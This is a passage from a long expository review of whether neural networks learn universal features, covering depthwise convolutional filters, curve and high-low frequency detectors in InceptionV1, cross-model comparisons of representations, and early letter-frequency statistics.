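Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested orientation directly with gratings at 36 orientations. For each layer, they calculated how well differences in the network's responses to pairs of gratings matched the differences in orientation. In most models, this score rose in the early layers and then fell. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, the score collapsed a tenth of the way through. In the DINO models, it stayed high until about 60% of the way through. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer.

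Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the data or the architecture. This ranking is tentative, because they had only one or two families of models for most methods, and these came with different training data. Larger and smaller models of the same family had almost identical curves except in AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but not deeper, so architecture also mattered in at least one case. A linear readout recovered orientation almost perfectly from every layer they tested, so even layers with low scores represent orientation, but less prominently.

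Dividing images into patches also affects the features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. People then labelled 200 features in each layer of three transformers. Early features were mostly simple ones such as colours and lines, as in convolutional networks. But one feature in the first layer responded to an L-shaped corner only if it was well aligned with the patch grid, and not if it was split between patches. A sliding filter would have responded to the corner in either position. Photographs contain no such grid, so this restriction comes from the architecture.

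## Eight spatial filters shared by depthwise convolutional networks

In most convolutional networks, only the first layer's filters are easy to interpret, because their inputs are red, green and blue pixel values. A deeper filter takes input from dozens or hundreds of channels, and what each channel represents varies between networks. Depthwise convolution makes deeper filters easier to compare because it separates spatial filtering from the mixing of channels.

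In an ordinary convolutional layer, output channel i is

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ,

where Xⱼ is input channel j, ∗ stands for convolution, and Kᵢⱼ is a grid of weights. There is a different grid for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise separable layer computes

Yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ).

Each input channel now has only one grid, Kⱼ. A second step, pointwise convolution, takes a weighted sum of the filtered channels at each position, with weights wᵢⱼ. With 96 input and 96 output channels and 7×7 filters, the ordinary layer has 9,216 grids and 451,584 weights, while the separable layer has 96 grids and 13,920 weights.

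Left, right, up and down mean the same thing for every such grid, so researchers can pool the grids from all layers of many networks. But two identical grids can detect different features. A vertical-edge filter detects changes in brightness if its channel carries brightness, and the side of a furry region if its channel carries a response to fur. The spatial operation recurs, but it is only part of a feature.

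### Clusters of filters

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million 7×7 filters, and as many 5×5 ones, from image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They left out each network's first layer, which is an ordinary convolution. To sort the filters, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compressed each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and then rebuilt the filter from that number. Rebuilding filters from evenly spaced numbers gave a continuous range of patterns, which the researchers divided by eye into about ten kinds. The most common were centre-surround spots and crosses, followed by edge-like patterns with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

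A filter counted as clustered if its correlation with the nearest rebuilt pattern was above 0.7. By this standard, the method classified 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent convolutional network, 81% in HorNet Tiny, which has a quite different design, and only 57% in ConvMixer. A grid of random numbers would almost never pass, but the standard is loose, since even vertical and diagonal edge filters on a 2×2 patch would count as the same pattern.

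The proportions of the patterns were similar within a model family, regardless of model size or the version of ImageNet used for training, but differed between families. Babaiee and colleagues concluded that architecture is the main influence on these proportions. Some networks with 5×5 filters also learned solid squares in one corner of the grid, mostly in one or two layers. The squares were always in the same corner within each model, and retraining one such model twice from different seeds reproduced the general pattern. The cause is unclear, but nothing in photographs obviously favours one corner of the grid.

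The starting weights also affected the trained filters. When the researchers started ConvMixer's filters as spots, crosses and edge patterns instead of random numbers, 96% of the filters were clustered after 50 epochs, and the proportions of each kind had hardly changed. Accuracy also rose from 66.4% to 69.0%, although they ran this comparison only once. Part of ConvMixer's low score is therefore probably due to noise left over from its random starting weights.

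### The master key hypothesis

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, that depthwise filters tend towards general sets of spatial filters for visual data, whatever the network's design, task or training images. To test this, they trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on the natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one that had learned its own filters. Repeating only the filters from the first three layers throughout the network also gave 86.9%, and shuffling filters among the layers gave 86.2%.

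In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues used the same division of ImageNet and found that accuracy fell as they copied deeper layers, which led many researchers to think that deep filters are specialised. But Yosinski's group copied whole layers, including the weights that mix channels. The newer experiment left the pointwise weights, which make up most of the network, free to adapt. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the spatial filters make up only about 1% of the 28 million weights.

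The source of the filters mattered more when the target dataset was small. Babaiee and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt to recognise breeds of cats and dogs from about 3,700 photographs, each time with frozen filters from an earlier network:

| What the earlier network had learned from | Accuracy on cats and dogs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 photographs of flowers | 45.2% |
| The same cats and dogs | 52.4% |
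| 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 56.0% |
| 75,000 photographs of food | 61.9% |
| 50,000 hand-drawn sketches | 63.9% |

The source dataset affected the results, which implies that these networks did not all converge on the same filters. Small datasets evidently produced worse filters, so any convergence requires enough varied images. Those images need not be photographs, since the sketches gave the best result.

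### Reducing thousands of filters to eight

The hypothesis did not specify how many master filters there are or what they look like. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set that could stand in for the filters of a trained network. They again trained an autoencoder to compress filters to one number, and rebuilt 50 candidates from evenly spaced numbers. They then replaced each trained filter f with af′ + b, where f′ is one of the candidates and a and b are single numbers. If f′ has a mean of zero and a length of 1, the best fit is

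a = f′ · f and b = the mean of f.

For example, if a filter has only three weights, (0.9, 0.1, −0.4), and the candidate is (0.71, 0, −0.71), then a is 0.92, b is 0.2, and the replacement is (0.85, 0.2, −0.45). The program tries every candidate and keeps the replacement closest to the original filter. Since a can be negative, each candidate also covers its sign-reversed copy, and b adds a uniform filter to the set. The later count of "eight filters" leaves out the sign-reversed copies and the uniform filter.

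The researchers removed candidates one at a time from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. At each step they tested the network without each remaining candidate and dropped the one whose absence reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about ten candidates were left and fell sharply once fewer than eight remained. The researchers then added four new candidates close to each of the best ten, repeated the search, and ended with eight.

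Four of the eight are tiny edge filters that each compare the centre pixel mainly with one neighbour (above, below, left or right). Two are wider edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical. The seventh has a bright centre with a weak negative surround, and the eighth is a small blob that blurs its input slightly.

Replacing the filters, with no further training, gave these accuracies on ImageNet:

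| Model | Spatial filters | Original | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced candidates | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy. A trained network is thus very sensitive to its spatial filters, and it could not have kept most of its accuracy unless the eight patterns resembled the filters it had learned. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a more demanding comparison than random filters because they came from the same autoencoder, and both ConvNeXt models failed almost completely with them.

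The eight patterns are still an approximation. The Huge model loses 3.5 points of accuracy, which is about a quarter more errors, and Tiny loses 6.3 points, which is over a third more. Tiny also did better with the selected eight than with all 50 original candidates, even though a larger set allows closer fits. Closeness in weights is therefore an imperfect guide to what a filter does for the network.

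The original search used a single model, but a second search, on the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico, found a similar set of eight. Using the original eight in HorNet Tiny lowered its score by 6.3 points, exactly as much as in the model they came from, so they are not peculiar to ConvNeXt. But both families use 7×7 filters, and their filters clustered well in the earlier study. ConvMixer, whose filters clustered worst, would be a harder test.

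### Training around frozen filters

Babaiee and colleagues next trained networks whose spatial filters were fixed to the eight patterns from the start, with only the uniform term b trainable. The factor a is unnecessary here because the pointwise weights can absorb it. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% with ordinary training and 82.9% when an extra stage of pretraining came first. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8%, half a percentage point below its usual score. The group's 2024 workshop paper, *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought*, had first reported that eight frozen filters were enough.

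Freezing the eight filters clearly helped on small datasets. A small ConvNeXt trained on the cats and dogs scored 36.3% with ordinary training, 56.0% with frozen filters from an ImageNet network, and 66.4% with the eight. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight did slightly worse than learned filters. Fixed filters leave the network less to learn from a few thousand photographs, but these eight also carry information from ImageNet, because the search that found them used ImageNet.

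Random frozen filters also do surprisingly well, which weakens these results as evidence for the eight. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, froze every spatial filter at its random starting values and trained only the mixing of channels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these networks were only slightly less accurate than fully trained ones, and the gap closed as the researchers added channels. Networks that learned spatial filters but kept random channel mixing did far worse.

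In the ResNet versions, each channel had nine random 3×3 filters. Nine such filters can normally be combined into any 3×3 filter, so the channel mixing could in principle rebuild whichever ones the network needed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy dropped considerably when every channel received the same nine. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a varied set works better because it covers more spatial frequencies. Their ConvMixer networks had only one 8×8 filter per channel, which limits rebuilding much more, yet random filters still came close to the accuracy of learned ones. Filters that left each pixel unchanged failed badly, so a network needs some spatial filtering, but apparently not any particular kind.

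Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, measured the covariance between the weights at different positions in trained filters, then drew new filters from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. These usually made better starting filters than independent random weights. The covariance could come from a different network, and for larger filters a ConvMixer with 32 channels was a better source than one with the full 256. Trockman and colleagues also gave a formula for the covariance that needs no training. It makes weights near the centre larger and neighbouring weights similar. In some cases, networks with frozen filters drawn using this formula did better than networks that trained their filters from an ordinary starting point.

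A random draw of this kind gives smooth, centred filters but no separate clusters of spots, crosses and edges, so a network can do well without the eight patterns. The replacement experiment is better evidence for the patterns than training around frozen filters, because it tests which filters networks learn rather than which ones they can work with.

### Deriving the filters from symmetry

Scale-space theory, which describes an image at every degree of blur, offers an explanation of why networks would learn these shapes. The theory, which goes back to Taizo Iijima's work in 1962, starts from requirements that any first stage of vision should arguably meet.

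If a blur treats every position alike, it can change the strength of a grating but not its spatial frequency, f. Let B(f, s) be the factor by which a blur of amount s weakens the grating. Blurring by s and then by t should be the same as blurring once by s + t, so

B(f, s) · B(f, t) = B(f, s + t), and therefore B(f, s) = exp(−s · h(f)).

If no direction is special, h depends only on how fine the stripes are. If no size is special either, h must be proportional to a power of f. The last requirement is that blurring never makes a local bright spot brighter, since that would create structure that was not in the image. Only the second power satisfies it, which gives

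B(f, s) = exp(−c s f²),

with c a constant. The blur with this effect is a Gaussian, a round blob whose weights follow a bell curve. Its derivatives measure how the blurred image changes from place to place. The first derivatives are edge filters, and adding the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions gives a centre-surround filter. The argument uses no photographs and no training.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, fitted the eight patterns with versions of these functions adapted to a pixel grid. They modelled the blob as a Gaussian, the wider edge filters as differences between the pixels on either side of the centre after blurring, and the four small edge filters as differences between adjacent pixels after blurring. The remaining pattern became a sharpening filter, which subtracts a centre-surround derivative from the image.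 The table compares this idealised set with the learned filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny:

| Spatial filters | Swapped in without retraining | Network trained with these filters |
|---|---|---|
| All learned filters | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Eight learned patterns | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight idealised patterns | 65.7% | 82.5% |

Lindeberg and colleagues emphasise the near-equality in the last column. But networks with random frozen filters also do well after training, so that column is weak evidence of how accurate the idealised shapes are. The middle column is more informative. Idealising the patterns lowered the score there by another 11 points, and five other ways of fitting them did worse. The frozen networks in this study also benefited from earlier training, because a fully trained network determined which of the eight patterns each channel received and the other weights started from a pretrained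 model.

The fit is also a weak test of the Gaussian form because the filters are small. The blob's fitted standard deviation is about 0.6 pixels. At that width, the weights along a row are roughly 0.01, 0.13, 0.72, 0.13 and 0.01, and almost any small round blob could have similar values.

Symmetry also leaves much undecided, since it allows Gaussian derivatives of every order, width and direction, and the eight filters are a small selection from these. All six edge filters are horizontal or vertical, although the theory assumes that no direction is special. A network can partly make up for this by mixing the horizontal and vertical derivatives to get edge filters at other angles. In a depthwise network, however, the two derivatives usually act on different channels, so this works well only if those channels carry similar signals. Some of the eight are also much more common than others. When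 Lindeberg and colleagues assigned each filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to its nearest pattern, 63% matched the blob and only 23% matched one of the six edge filters.

### The same components in ordinary networks

The patterns may not come only from the depthwise design. Single filters in the deeper layers of ordinary convolutional networks do not show such clean patterns, but Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, found related patterns in the principal components of those layers. They trained a VGG network with 7×7 filters on ImageNet, pooled all the spatial grids in each layer, and calculated the components along which the grids vary most.

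From the second layer on, every layer had nearly the same leading components, differing mainly in how much variance each component accounted for. These components appeared with both 3×3 and 5×5 filters and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random labels. The first layer had different components, so this finding is separate from the familiar one that first layers learn Gabor filters. In Altair's terms, the deeper layers of ordinary and depthwise networks may favour similar spans, while the depthwise networks also learn a recognisable basis.

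Some of this agreement follows from symmetry alone. Take filters that are three pixels wide, and suppose that their statistics are the same after swapping left and right. Their covariance matrix then has the form

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | p | q | r |
| Centre | q | u | q |
| Right | r | q | p |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1) gives (p − r) times the same vector for any values of p, q, r and u, so an edge filter is always one of the principal components. If neighbouring weights also tend to have the same sign, the other two components are a blob and a centre-surround pattern. Networks could therefore share these components even if they had little else in common beyond mirror symmetry and smoothness.

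### Images, symmetry and the pixel grid

The training images clearly have some influence on the filters. Babaiee and colleagues found no clear patterns in the filters of ConvMixers trained on either ten ImageNet classes or CIFAR-10. Yet Trockman and colleagues found structured covariances in ConvMixers trained on CIFAR-10, and Guth and Ménard's components also appeared in networks trained on that dataset. These findings are compatible if training on a small dataset moves filters only slightly toward the usual patterns, so that noise from the starting weights hides the pattern in any single filter but averages out over many.

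It is harder to tell whether the images matter for their detailed statistics or only for their symmetries. Photographs show similar things at many positions and sizes, and mirror images of most scenes look equally natural. The assumptions of scale-space theory are reasonable because images roughly have these symmetries, so explaining the filters by symmetry partly explains them by the data. But an explanation from symmetry would predict the same filters for any images with the same symmetries, including the sketches that produced such useful filters.

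The edge filters' strict alignment with rows and columns, the small edge filters' half-pixel shifts from the centre, and the squares in the corners of 5×5 filters all suggest that the pixel grid plays a role. However, photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges, which could also explain the alignment. Training on photographs turned by 45 degrees would help distinguish the two explanations, because the filters should turn with the photographs unless the grid determines their orientation.

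Networks can also share spatial filters at every depth and still compute different features. Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial filters to the shared components and compared how networks had learned to mix channels. Networks trained on different sets of natural images had similar channel weights through many layers, though less so towards the output. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level for a random rotation and 1 is the highest expected. Two networks trained on different random labels were much more similar to each other. The kind of label therefore changed how the networks combined their filtered channels, even though it hardly changed the spatial components.

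## Curve detectors in image classifiers

A network has to mix channels to get from edges to shapes. The best-studied results of this mixing are the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues used as their leading example of universality. They are in layer mixed3b, four layers above the first edge filters, and each responds to curves that bend in one direction. Altair's doubts begin at about this level.

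### From edges to curves

InceptionV1's first layer has Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters, as other classifiers do, but its filters are messier, probably because little of the training signal reached the early layers. In the second layer, some units combine a Gabor filter with its negative, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The third layer combines such units in spatial arrangements. About a quarter of its units detect lines, and others detect tiny curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has detectors for larger curves, but these also respond weakly to curves that bend the opposite way.

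A 5×5 grid of weights connects each unit in mixed3a to each curve detector in mixed3b. The positive weights lie along an arc when the mixed3a unit detects curves of the same orientation, so the mixed3b detector adds up matching short curves along a longer one. The weights along the arc are negative when the mixed3a unit detects curves of the opposite orientation.

This subtraction can remove the weak responses. Suppose one early detector responds with 1 to an upward curve and 0.3 to a downward one, and the opposite detector responds with 0.3 to the upward curve and 1 to the downward one. Subtracting the second detector's response from the first's gives 0.7 for the upward curve and −0.7 for the downward one, and the network then sets the negative value to zero. In mixed3b, the weak responses to opposite curves have disappeared.

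The arc of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve that the neuron detects. Olah and colleagues took this regularity as a sign that the weights implement a curve-detecting algorithm that people can read. Their reading is approximate, because they obtained each grid by multiplying two successive sets of weights, ignoring the step in between that sets negative values to zero, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

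### Testing whether the units detect curves

Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly excite one of these units, so the unit could conceivably detect clocks, or something else that tends to occur with curves. To test this, the researchers drew curves with different orientations, radii and backgrounds. Some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the unit's average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the responses grew as the researchers rounded off the corners.

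The detectors also respond to curves at different orientations. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's response faded and the response of the detector for the next orientation rose. In another test, a program started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to increase a unit's response. It always produced a curve, even when the researchers made it generate images as different from each other as possible.

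A member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one unit had responded to them. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves, but strong responses are rare. Weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to misfires and labelling errors, because they found faint curves in many of the other images when they traced which earlier units had caused the response. This is plausible, but it uses the unit's own inputs to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

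In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built replacements for the learned curve detectors. They set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade detectors responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones did, so the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. However, a test with drawn curves cannot show whether the learned units also respond to features absent from the drawings.

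Together these tests are strong evidence that the units detect curves, though not very robustly. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve's orientation or radius could change a unit's response by several standard deviations.

### The same detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every reasonably complex vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, all trained on ImageNet. They also reported that a couple of low-level features seemed to form in InceptionV3, in models trained on the scene photographs of Places365, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

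The comparison relied on inspecting units, without a score for how well they matched. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They said it would be better to characterise several features in detail, then show that these features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To establish that circuits are universal too, they said researchers should show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model.

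Curve detectors in many models, including some trained on Places365, respond more strongly if short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. This quirk makes the resemblance between the detectors more convincing, because two unrelated features that merely happened to correlate would be unlikely to share it. The researchers considered several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels, the texture of fur, or a side effect of an easy way to wire a curve detector, but did not clearly favour any of them. There is a hint of the same effect in macaques, where one of the images that most excited a cell in V4, a later visual area, was a round shape with lines projecting outwards.

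All the networks on Olah and colleagues' list are convolutional, so they all use sliding filters, which make it easy to detect the same curve anywhere in an image. Vision transformers would be a harder test, because a curve with a radius of 60 pixels crosses several 16-pixel patches, and a transformer can detect it only after combining information from those patches.

### Fine detail beside smooth areas

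Physiologists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals, so researchers who looked for such units in networks knew what to expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature of InceptionV1 that they had not expected. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Together, the units' orientations cover the full circle.

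To find out how these units work, the researchers factorised their incoming weights, which means that they approximated them by a small number of shared patterns. They found two groups of earlier units, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, both largely regardless of orientation. Write H for the response of the first group and L for the response of the second. A detector for fine detail on the left then computes roughly

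(H on the left − H on the right) + (L on the right − L on the left).

If the left side is finely textured and the right side is smooth, both brackets are positive. If the whole area has the same texture, they cancel. The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer detail.

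The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one fine and one coarse component, arranged in nearly the same way. This comes closer to the standard that Olah and colleagues had set, because it compares circuits as well as units. A factorisation into two parts always yields two, so the evidence is that one was fine and the other coarse each time. The examples still do not show how often the feature forms, and in an AlexNet trained on Places the researchers found only a few candidates.

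These detectors may depend partly on how cameras focus. Photographers often focus on an object and let the background blur, which puts fine detail next to smooth areas at the object's edge. The feature might be less useful to a network trained on pictures with everything in focus. But blur cannot be the only source, because the units also respond to brushed metal beside a shiny screen and to the text of a watermark.

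### A similar cell in the mouse

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that using artificial networks to predict a feature that neuroscientists then found in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a related kind of cell in mouse V1. They trained a model to predict the responses of individual cells, used it to generate varied images that should each strongly excite a given cell, and checked these predictions in live mice. Many different images excited the same cell, but they differed only in one part of its receptive field. That part responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, while the other part required a fixed pattern.

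According to the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, the two parts prefer different spatial frequencies. In natural images that strongly excited the cells, the division between the parts tended to line up with object boundaries marked by a difference in spatial frequency. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen announcement that an animal needs this kind of information to separate an object from its background. InceptionV1 mainly uses its high-low frequency detectors for the same purpose.

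The match is only partial, because both sides of InceptionV1's detectors respond to almost any pattern of the right fineness, while one side of the mouse cell responds only to a particular pattern. The two lines of research also had some contact, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, who later co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing links with neuroscience. However, the method did not require anyone to guess in advance what the cells would detect. A mouse's visual system also does not develop by looking at photographs, so the feature is less likely to be just a product of camera focus, although eyes also blur things at the wrong distance.

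### Orientations missing from single neurons

Olah and colleagues described InceptionV1's curve detectors as covering every orientation. A closer look at the individual neurons showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers knew of a partial explanation: some neurons in the same layer respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

Such double curve detectors may be a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this idea with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity x as

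x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. As in sparse coding, a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input.

Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each of InceptionV1's first five layers, using the layer's responses to ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the branch where curve detectors are concentrated, and could learn eight times as many features as that branch has neurons. Some of its features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no single neuron detected.

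One double curve neuron split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two orientations and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double curve feature was weaker and the two single curve features were stronger, as one would expect if the suspicion was correct. In the same layer, a neuron that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

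A simplified example shows how counting neurons can miss a feature:

| Pattern in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left curve | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right curve | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 |

Someone who examined the neurons one by one would find a double curve detector and a fur detector with a weak secondary response, but no detector for a single curve. But each pattern produces a different combination of responses, so an autoencoder with three features could describe each pattern with one active feature. Two of the three features would be curve detectors.

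This also affects comparisons between networks. Suppose a second network has a neuron that responds only to left curves. If left and right curves each appear at 10% of positions, and never at the same position, the correlation between this neuron and neuron 1 is only 0.67, although both networks distinguish left curves perfectly. Matching neurons one to one, as Li and colleagues did, can therefore make two networks look more different than they are. Finding no neuron for some orientation also doesn't show that the network lacks the feature.

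Counting an autoencoder's features does not give a definite number of curve detectors either. Orientation is continuous, so a larger set of features might divide the circle more finely, and what happened to the double curve feature depended on the penalty. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity can also learn different features. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples but does not systematically defend the general pattern. It covers only one network, so it does not show whether the additional curve detectors recur in others.

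### Beyond curves

In the layer after mixed3b, features become harder to interpret. One unit there responds to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, which would make it closer to an object detector than a curve detector. The features also reflect the training data more clearly. Mixed3b already contains detectors for places where fur parts, and the researchers thought these were probably specific to ImageNet's emphasis on dogs, which includes more than a hundred breeds.

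Two large studies measured how much networks agree at different depths, and both included vision transformers. They looked for dimensions along which networks distinguish images, not for particular features such as curves. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, used four groups of networks:

| What differed | Networks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 36,596 |
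| Architecture | 19 classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 ResNet-50 networks | 43,132 |
| Seed, with no training | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 |

For every layer, principal components were calculated from each channel's strongest response anywhere in the image. Each component counted as one dimension, and a weighted sum of another network's responses was used to predict its values on 872 photographs. A dimension's universality score is the median correlation between predicted and actual values across the other networks in the group, measured on images not used to fit the weights.

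Scores ranged from 0 to 1. In all three trained groups, most dimensions scored near 0 and a small minority scored very high. The distributions were similar at all depths, with highly universal dimensions even in the deepest layers tested. This counts against the idea that only the lowest level is universal. However, part of the agreement in late layers may come from different layers of the other network, because the predictions could draw on all its layers at once. The large number of dimensions near 0 also overstates the disagreement between networks, because a component along which the responses hardly vary counts as much as the largest one.

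Universal dimensions in late layers captured more than edges and colours. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal dimensions from the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks and arranged the photographs by their similarity on those dimensions. This arrangement had a correlation of 0.35 with the similarity of the photographs' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. Untrained networks also had universal dimensions, but these mostly captured broad gradients of brightness, and the correlation was 0.03.

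Chen and Bonner also compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. Brain activity predicted the universal dimensions of trained networks well and those of untrained networks much less well, so the comparison helps distinguish universal dimensions that require learning from those that recur without it.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers. They used 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. For each model they calculated the similarity of every pair of images,

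Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the model's response to image i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated the whole table of similarities by WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each image.

Each dimension's score is the squared cosine between its column and the matching column in another model, corrected for chance and averaged over the other models. Columns are matched one to one between each pair of models. If two columns each picked out 100 images equally and shared 70 of them, the squared cosine would be 0.49. The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. Repeating the calculation on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models.

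Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, average universality did not differ significantly between convolutional networks, transformers and two smaller groups. Architecture could still have an effect, because the confidence interval for the share of variation it explained extended to 29%. The averages could also be similar if each kind of model agreed mainly with its own kind. This is less likely because, when Mahner and colleagues scored models only against models of other architectures, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the original ones.

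Their main results come from each model's second-to-last layer, but they repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. They also showed people the images that scored highest on a dimension and asked whether these shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The last column gives the correlation between a dimension's universality and the share of people who saw a common concept, whether or not they also saw a common visual property.

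| Position in the network | Average universality | Correlation with shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Average universality declines throughout the network and does not recover at the level of objects, where Altair was more confident again. However, the late dimensions that do recur are mostly ones people recognise as concepts. In the second-to-last layer, 80% of the most universal dimensions were semantic or mixed, while people could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. This fits Altair's greater confidence about objects, but it doesn't show a dip at the level of combined curves.

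The decline is hard to interpret because Mahner and colleagues compared each depth only with the same depth in other models. In the second-to-last layer, untrained networks agreed with each other (0.223) about as much as trained models did (0.196). But their dimensions differed from those of trained models, with a score of only 0.047 between the two groups. Shared input could account for even more of the agreement in early layers, as Kapoor and colleagues found for other measures.

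Training also affected which models had universal dimensions. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise scored lowest. Among four versions of AlexNet that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

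## Letter and word frequencies in language models

The lowest-level statistics of text are easier to determine than those of photographs, because text is a sequence of separate symbols that can be counted. Altair listed letter frequencies alongside edge detectors among the concepts most likely to be objective. For letters, researchers can calculate exactly what a learner should find in the data and then check when real language models find it.

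### Letter counts and entropy

In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. Slides from the Santa Fe Institute note that he first removed the punctuation and the spaces between words. According to Scientific American, the letter after a consonant was a vowel 66.3% of the time, and the letter after a vowel was another vowel only 12.8% of the time. These two figures determine the overall share of vowels, v:

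v = 0.128v + 0.663(1 − v), and therefore v = 0.432.

Because vowels and consonants tend to alternate, the number of vowels varied much less from one passage to the next than it would in a random string with the same share of vowels. Link (2006), in *Traces of the Mouth*, describes how Markov made a comparison text without this dependence between adjacent letters by writing the letters into a table row by row and reading them out column by column. Link also applied Markov's analysis to randomly selected words and concluded that the pattern of random variation in the vowel counts did not come from the author's individual style.

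Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how much such statistics help in predicting English. The measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next letter in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If letter i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

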